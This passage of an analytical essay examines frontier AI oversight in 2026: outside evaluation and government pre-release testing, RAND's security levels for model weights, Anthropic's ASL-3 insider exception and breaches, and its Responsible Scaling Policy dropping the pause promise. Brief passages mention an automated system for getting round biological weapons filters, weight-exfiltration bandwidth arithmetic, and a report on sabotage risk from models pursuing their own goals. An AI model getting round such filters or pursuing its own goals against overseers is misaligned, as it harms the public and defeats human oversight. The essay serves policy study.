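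METR reported that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 evaluation did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organisation had redacted from its earlier GPT-5 report, including OpenAI's detailed answers to a checklist of questions and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

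### Governments add testing time and take it away

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". A developer could offer much less time. The scheme covers only models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency, using a classified test. It does not require the government to use that time to examine risks from biological weapons or loss of control. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

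In practice, the government has asked for more than early access. Three weeks after the order, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI continued its safety tests during the limited preview, so the request gave it testing time it might not otherwise have taken.

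The scheme applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This limit is odd if the purpose is to find dangers before it's too late, because a developer can restrict a closed model after release but can't recall an open one.

The US government also interfered with British testing. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American officials had examined them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days earlier the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Britain's AI minister,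 Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The UK institute had already missed another model that month, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not give the institute access before release, although similar American organisations had it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had recently paused some outside hacking tests after an incident, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but it is unclear why it excluded the institute. The lack of a British test in autumn 2026 is therefore poor evidence that a developer was unwilling to be tested.

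### What the public learns about testing time

Developers are more willing to say that outsiders tested a model than to say how long the testers had access. Of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, four named their testers and Z.ai said it had commissioned none. Only two said how long any tester had continuous access, and both chose "more than two weeks" although "more than three" was also an option.

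The documents for the newest models are often just as vague. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and that outsiders tested versions with and without safety training, but its section on external testing gives no durations. OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions "rigorous" internal and external jailbreak testing without giving its length. Developers do sometimes disclose unflattering figures, however. Anthropic's own system card is the source for the figure of three working days that the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6.

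Testing periods have probably stayed short because longer ones delay launches, and not only because the public can't easily judge them. The public finds it about as hard to judge how deep a tester's access was as how long it lasted. Yet since 2024 developers have given testers visible reasoning, details of their monitoring and models without safeguards, while the disclosed periods have mostly stayed between a few days and three weeks. Deeper access carries some security risk but doesn't postpone a launch.

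## Protecting model weights from theft

Training a frontier model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Processing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. A thief can also remove the model's safety training and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall.

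RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Thefts by governments would be harder to count. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of operations by the best-resourced states.

If developers put off whatever is expensive and hard to observe, they should neglect weight security more than almost anything else.

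### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Standard commercial security products, login with more than a password |
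| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
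| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A network cut off from the outside world, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND stresses that extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one way in. A developer with several SL4 measures may therefore still be at SL2 if it lets too many employees copy the weights.

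The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offers its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, and nobody inspects developers to certify that they meet a level.

### Why stronger security slows research

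Researchers at a frontier developer constantly work with the weights, to train a model further or to study how it behaves. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests a compromise in which researchers use the weights through software that lets them run experiments but not copy the files. Someone has to build that software, and it will never allow every experiment a researcher might want to try.

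Limits on outgoing data involve a similar trade-off. A thief who can send out 10 gigabits a second could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. If the developer caps the flow at 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. The text that customers receive is small enough that it might fit under a low cap, but researchers who move large files between computers would run into the cap constantly. RAND's experts disagreed about this too, with some calling such limits incredibly useful and nearly painless and others calling them useless and harmful to legitimate work.

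According to RAND, SL4 requires developers to sacrifice far more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do, and it may require changes to how data centres are built. At SL5, the developer would keep its weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers, and would supervise everyone who enters.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three years. In *Security*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Thiergart (2025) explained why the methods governments use for secret work don't suit AI companies. Official security clearances take too long, and many engineers aren't US citizens. Thiergart said that dividing a project so that each person knows only one part of it would slow research prohibitively. Few engineers would agree to move to the remote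 places where companies build data centres. Thiergart also said it was an open question whether a developer could keep running its models for users at all under SL5. If it couldn't, it would lose nearly all its revenue.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, even though its list of measures deliberately excluded any that would need novel research. Several of the devices on the list didn't exist yet, and some of the work would take years. The field had only just begun to agree on the details by May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

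### Estimates of current security

No developer publishes a RAND security level (SL) that an outsider has checked, so the available figures are informed guesses. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart noted that the companies don't state their levels publicly.

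*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published about a year later, puts frontier developers broadly at SL3 without assessing each company individually. The two estimates suggest some progress, but different people made them by unknown methods, so the apparent rise may not be real.

Later statements from better-placed organisations are no more precise. A newer RAND report, on protecting the ideas behind a model rather than its weights, says that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures that its lower levels require. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of Congress that established practices are the right foundation for securing frontier AI, but didn't give a security level for any of the Forum's members.

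Established practices can probably get a developer to SL3, but RAND was clear that they aren't enough against a determined and capable state, at least for a system connected to the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also warns that current best practice doesn't reach SL5.

Anthropic comes closest to describing its own position in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, but says it can't guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers.

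These estimates are weak evidence, but they broadly agree. Nobody with relevant experience has publicly estimated that a frontier developer could stop a determined state agency from stealing its model. The estimates are still more useful here than the disclosure scores for weight security, which don't distinguish companies that keep their security measures private from companies with poor security.

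### The levels that developers plan to reach

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. It recommends SL4 for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement, and SL3 for models slightly less capable than that. The framework does not commit the company to following these recommendations and gives few details of how it would carry them out.

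OpenAI doesn't use RAND's levels. Its framework requires security controls for models with "High" capabilities. Models with "Critical" capabilities need extra controls, which apply during development even if OpenAI never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises this as an exception among safety frameworks, but finds the details of the extra controls vague or missing. Those controls matter more now that GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level for hacking.

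Anthropic also wrote its own standard, ASL-3, for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For more dangerous models, it now recommends SL4 to the whole industry rather than committing to it. Google DeepMind therefore has the clearest target of the three, while Anthropic has published the most about what it has done.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

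Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must now log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the permission later expires. Company devices run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra reviews.

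Anthropic also began to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called this control experimental and its first version preliminary. The limits were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult, but Anthropic expected to tighten them over time. Setting them also forced the company to find out where its data was going.

By then 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need. That is a considerable expense, and customers can't see it when they use Claude. ASL-3 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that developers put off costly, hidden measures, at least up to the level of security it requires.

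But Anthropic had lowered that level about a week before. On 14 May it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) so that ASL-3 no longer has to stop "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines them as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. ASL-3 also excludes state agencies that target Anthropic in particular, but it still covers other employees, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies.

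RAND's SL3 has no such exception for insiders. RAND treats the risk from insiders as one of the main reasons for SL3, and lists disgruntled employees among the attackers it should stop. ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on this point but stronger on others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* classes ASL-3's list of approved software as an SL4 measure, and its limits on outgoing data as a step towards another SL4 measure.

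Two explanations for the timing are plausible, and both may be true. Anthropic may have concluded that stopping its own trusted engineers had never been realistic, and corrected the policy before it applied. Or it may have seen that it would miss the standard, and changed it rather than risk delaying the model. In both cases, stronger protection against insiders would have taken time that Anthropic didn't want to spend. The public announcement of ASL-3 got far more attention than the narrower definition, which was in a footnote.

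### Could staff at the cloud companies take the weights?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this probably broke the company's own policy. The argument in Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has four steps:

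- The policy commits Anthropic to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
- Copies of Claude's weights are in a large number of ordinary data centres that the three cloud companies control.
- If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
- A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

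Habryka's complaint was that a company should follow its public commitments as written. He didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Clinton couldn't discuss specific partnerships, but added by email that the 14 May change dealt with the concern.

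Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, took the same view of the change and doubted that cloud companies have teams dedicated to stealing from their partners. Karnofsky read the policy as counting people at a partner company with authorised access to the weights as insiders, so ASL-3 doesn't require protection against them. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when readers might have expected 50 to 100.

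Under further questioning, Karnofsky said that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The policy instead refers to access to the systems that process the weights, and he wasn't sure why. Habryka pointed out that Karnofsky's definition brought back the original objection. Most people who could physically reach a cloud company's machines aren't authorised to see the weights, so they wouldn't be sophisticated insiders, and ASL-3 security would have to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he wasn't confident, and he promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

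The two sides disagreed about the meaning of "insider" and about a fact. A better definition would have settled the first disagreement. RAND's report gives company employees as an example of insiders but doesn't specify whether a partner's employees count.

To find out whether someone at a cloud company could take Anthropic's model weights, an outsider would need to know how each company sets up its machines, who can enter the buildings, and whether anyone could falsify the entry records. Anthropic has good reasons to keep those details from potential thieves, and it may also owe its partners confidentiality. Attempting the theft as a test would be a crime without the consent of everyone involved. The lack of any known theft doesn't help answer the question, because a successful thief would try to leave no trace.

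Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, and has used outside auditors. But the public can't see what the auditors found at any particular data centre. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is processing it, might eventually reduce how much developers need to trust the host. RAND lists it under SL4 and judged in 2024 that it was not ready for everyday use.

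Habryka makes a strong case that the policy was badly worded. The claim that Anthropic was failing to protect its weights is based on informed guesses about other companies' data centres. The replies rely on the word of two employees, one of whom admitted being unsure.

### Ordinary protections and the 2026 breach

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky later gave a mixed account of the policy's effect on security. Karnofsky credits the policy with a company-wide effort that made Anthropic build up its security capacity faster. Much of that effort went into a few measures that seemed especially promising for protecting weights, above all the limits on outgoing data. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, despite the worry that the focus on weights drew effort away from "unsexy" work.

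The staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it meant the lower standard, which doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If so, the company's most ambitious security work went beyond what its own standard required, while simpler work was delayed.

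This looks like the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people shift their effort to the tasks that others can measure. Anthropic could describe its limits on outgoing data as something new in a public report, while a hundred small repairs to its internal systems would have been much harder to present as an achievement. But the experts were interested in such limits before the report came out, and Karnofsky doesn't mention publicity as a motive.

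Several incidents in 2026 fit Karnofsky's worry. In March, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the new model Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic intended. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool Claude Code.

The most serious incident came in April. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to only a limited number of companies because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced this plan. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group still had access when the story appeared on 21 April. The group had reportedly not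 used the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect outside the contractor's systems.

The group could use the model, but nothing in these reports suggests that it could copy the weights, so the breach is only indirect evidence about weight security. It does show that Anthropic couldn't fully control who accessed its most sensitive model through an outside firm, which is close to the weakness Habryka had described five months earlier. The public learned of the breach from a source who spoke to a journalist, not from Anthropic, so similar failures elsewhere could easily have stayed secret.

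Anthropic had accepted a visible cost by restricting the model to a few customers, but the hidden part of the measure, keeping everyone else out, failed on the first day. That fits the subtler form of the claim, though one breach does not prove neglect. RAND notes that Google, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies all suffered severe breaches after investing heavily in security.

In October, outside researchers found a way to access some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT data in less than 12 hours, according to a second-hand summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity and that the researchers hadn't reached any source code or model weights. If that is right, the company guards its weights better than its ordinary systems, as one would expect from Karnofsky's account.

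By then Anthropic had changed its priorities. Early in 2026 it had planned an experiment to test how its research would work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet. In May it postponed the deadline for the first phase from the middle of the month to the end of September so that the same people could speed up basic improvements. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company expected this to do more for safety and that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

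The experiment went ahead, and by October Anthropic had built small isolated environments to measure how much they reduced productivity. It hadn't put much work into the matching physical security, but it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of an internal list of basic improvements by July 2027. In October it added goals for physical security, because it is building more data centres of its own. It removed some details from the public version of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders won't be able to check much of the result.

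### Security that protects the developer's own business

Companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models from rivals. In the adoption model, this is part of b, the private benefit, which can justify security even when it is expensive and invisible.

OpenAI may be an exception to the claim about cost and visibility. Press reports in 2025 described how it had restricted its own staff's access to new technology because it feared copying by rivals such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI accepted slower and less open research for a measure that earned it hardly any public credit. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI has published little about these measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says only that there is some evidence that OpenAI may be taking steps beyond SL3.

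Commercial security doesn't always protect a model's weights. A rival can also imitate a model by training its own on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because distillation doesn't require them. Meserole warned Congress that a copy made this way can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Ideas are also harder to guard than weights. An engineer can remember the design of a model, and Thiergart notes that an important algorithm may be only a few lines of code. Thiergart also mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. A developer that worries mainly about trade secrets may therefore spend its money controlling what employees can read and discuss, which does little to stop a hacker from copying the weights.

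A developer's commercial interests can make its weights less secure. Anthropic sells Claude through three cloud companies because customers want to buy it there, and each extra data centre that holds the weights is another place from which someone could steal them.

A developer's own interest also justifies less security than the public would want. Ordinary criminals, departing employees and business rivals can cost a developer money, and they are roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop. A foreign intelligence agency might use a stolen model for weapons research or cyberattacks, but most of that harm would fall on other people. Developers that considered only their own business would therefore probably stop around SL3, which is roughly their estimated level.

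### Invisibility, cost or no known solution

Nobody had reached SL5 in 2024 because there was no known way to do it. That explains much less about the lower levels, since RAND didn't describe SL4 as impossible and developers have already taken some SL4 measures. Careful configuration and control over contractors could have prevented the lapses of spring 2026 without new technology. The unsolved problems also don't justify starting research late. Anthropic began its experiment with isolated networks only in April 2026, nearly two years after RAND's report.

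Developers' choices depend more on how much a measure would slow their work. When Anthropic described its new checks on code, it emphasised that they wouldn't slow its engineers down significantly. Developers have postponed measures that would slow engineers down significantly, such as isolated networks. Anthropic's leadership thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the next danger thresholds within two years, and its staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time except to pause AI development, perhaps for years, or to prioritise security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also argued that Anthropic shouldn't do this alone while its rivals carried on.

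Karnofsky helped relax the policy, so he has a reason to call the old requirement unreasonable. But his argument agrees with RAND's account of what the highest security levels demand, and few companies would willingly admit that they could have better security if they were willing to slow down. His argument is the best available evidence that cost is the main obstacle above SL3.

The low visibility of security measures probably affects adoption too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of cost. No security measure is cheap enough and hidden enough to allow a clean comparison, and commercial security shows that developers will pay for hidden measures that benefit them. Secrecy does reduce the pressure from outside criticism that works elsewhere. Critics noticed at once that Grok 4 had no system card, but they couldn't similarly see that a developer had given too many people access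 to its weights.

Inspection could restore some of that pressure. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created these regimes believed market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate protection. All the successful regimes needed audits or reports to check that companies complied, and a way to penalise those that didn't.

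Mitch and colleagues compare four options for regulating AI security. They expect self-regulation to produce the least security, because each company would choose its own practices. Government-enforced standards, with inspections and official attempts to break in, would offer the best chance of stopping foreign states but place the heaviest burden on developers. An inspector with access to the cloud companies' data centres could probably have answered Habryka's question. Inspection wouldn't make isolated networks easier to work in, but a rule that applied to every developer would keep compliance from putting any of them behind its rivals.

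## Promises whose cost comes later

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers once its models reached certain danger thresholds. It had not yet declared that any model had reached them. Anthropic had to do very little to make the promise, but keeping it might have meant pausing development for years.

Safety frameworks contain many promises of this kind. A developer promises to add certain safeguards, or to stop, if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. The developer earns goodwill when it publishes the promise, but bears the full burden only if a model reaches that point.

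Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a promise brings a developer $9 million in goodwill and has a 10% chance of requiring a pause that costs $400 million. The expected cost is $40 million, so a developer that cared only about money and meant to keep its word wouldn't make the promise. If it could instead rewrite the promise at a cost of $30 million in lost trust, the expected cost would be $3 million and the promise would be profitable. Even a developer that sincerely meant to pause might later notice that rewriting the promise would cost $370 million less.

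The developer also usually runs the tests that decide whether a promise's condition has been met, so it can interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour. A conditional promise is best judged by what the developer does when the condition is met or is about to be.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP".

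Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model every three months and whenever its effective computing power (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning well before the model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning before the next set of protections was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model was already past the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

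The first version gave rivals' behaviour very little weight. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would have to consult governments first and, as far as possible, make its case publicly. A footnote added that other companies having dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have them too.

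The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate the risk.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair description of the 2024 text but a generous one of the 2023 text, which didn't let Anthropic drop commitments just because an ordinary competitor had weak safeguards.

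### Smaller changes before 2026

Anthropic also relaxed some less expensive requirements. When it published the second version of its policy, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to provide the promised safety margin, and the new policy no longer fixed the size of that margin. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that rushing tests made them worse.

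In the first version, Anthropic promised to define the tests for the next danger level, ASL-4, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 protections. It withdrew this promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3. This may not have mattered much, because the same update described two higher thresholds in more detail. In May, Anthropic narrowed its definition of ASL-3 security to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders.

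Anthropic announced and explained all these changes, and some probably improved its work. But the changes also show that the company could easily revise a requirement it had just missed or would soon have to meet.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no general promise to pause. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security at about RAND's SL4 for models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons and for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

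The new version still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic would lose relatively little by delaying in either case, because it would be far ahead or its rivals would be bearing similar costs. Neither promise would apply if a careless rival were close behind, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

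Anthropic would also struggle to establish that either situation existed. Karnofsky concedes that the company finds it very hard to know how well its competitors manage risk and, to some extent, how capable their models are. He describes these commitments as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify going ahead, whereas a system card mostly describes one model. If the argument depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

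The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public and to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't reach them.

### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew its promise before having to act on it rather than breaking it.

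Karnofsky adds that there may be a long period when a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince anyone that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, for example, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. He expects that a company that paused during such a period would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks that a company is more credible when it calls for restraint while in the lead, so one that fell behind might find it harder to win support for regulation. He accepts that it might someday be right for one company to pause while others continue, but he doesn't believe anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

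Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown and could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

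Some evidence suggests that these judgements were becoming difficult. One lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly hard and relied more on subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had already done much of that work, because it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

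The old promise also produced little preparation. Karnofsky recalls that work on ASL-4, whose goals seemed daunting and abstract, lacked the urgency of work on ASL-3. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon.

### The case against

Critics think Anthropic exchanged a costly promise for documents. One wrote in a reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company's hands. The critic therefore considered the change a broken promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions. The critic had also long thought Anthropic could not stop state-backed hackers, and had predicted that the company would change the requirement before having to meet it.

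The two sides therefore largely agree that Anthropic couldn't have kept the security promise while staying competitive. They disagree about whether it was acceptable to benefit from the promise in the meantime. Karnofsky admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

The argument about honesty also has a weakness. A company that loses nothing by admitting a danger can admit it more easily, but the admission also achieves less. Anthropic could instead have kept its commitment to pause and let an independent body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a model could double the pace of AI progress and the public report leaves out important information. Karnofsky replies that there is little experience with such reviews. Many potential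 reviewers also have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but changed their minds after studying it more closely. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and the 2024 exception had already made the promise conditional. They thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the new documents, especially the coverage of internal models, and noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing protection.

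This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it makes the old one look worse. If well-informed observers never expected Anthropic to pause, the promise was worth less than its prominence suggested. Williams and Freund also remain concerned that Anthropic is largely assessing itself. They point out that it could have added binding promises that would have demanded little of it, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals or board approval for the most capable models.

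### Four updates in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. None of the updates restored the promise to pause.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
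| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the research threshold again; limits who must see the full Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has removed material |

The changes to the research threshold could matter most. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

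Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate because new ideas were getting harder to find, but AI tools kept it at the old rate. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic defines the threshold this way because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may just continue. But the threshold also determines when outside review becomes mandatory and when the two remaining promises to delay can apply, so a narrower definition may postpone the review and both promises.

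Version 3.2 partly makes up for this, because the Trust can now request a review without waiting for the threshold. In the current text, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The company gave up nothing by writing this, and it still decides whether to pause.

### What became of the roadmap's goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports, among the roadmap's first results, that the company built an automated system almost three months ahead of schedule to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with participants in its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations and took at most two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

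Anthropic also finished a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights. Its internal study of how long to keep customers' data was completed three days early, and the company then decided not to set a public goal based on the results. The experiment with isolated networks missed its first deadline.

In October Anthropic retired a goal about making its models follow their published constitution. It had promised a systematic check of its training data, but stopped running the check routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company also admitted that it had tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour less extensively than intended.

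Non-binding goals can evidently lead to real work, some of it hard for outsiders to see. Karnofsky had predicted this, since he credits the old policy's results mostly to the fear of missing a public goal. But Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach, and none of the ones it completed required it to stop selling or training a model. So these results are weak evidence of what the company would do if a goal became very expensive.

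### How other developers treat their rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow for rivals with weaker safeguards, but their wording differs a great deal.

| Framework | When the developer may do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case public where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
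| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Nothing stated in the clause |
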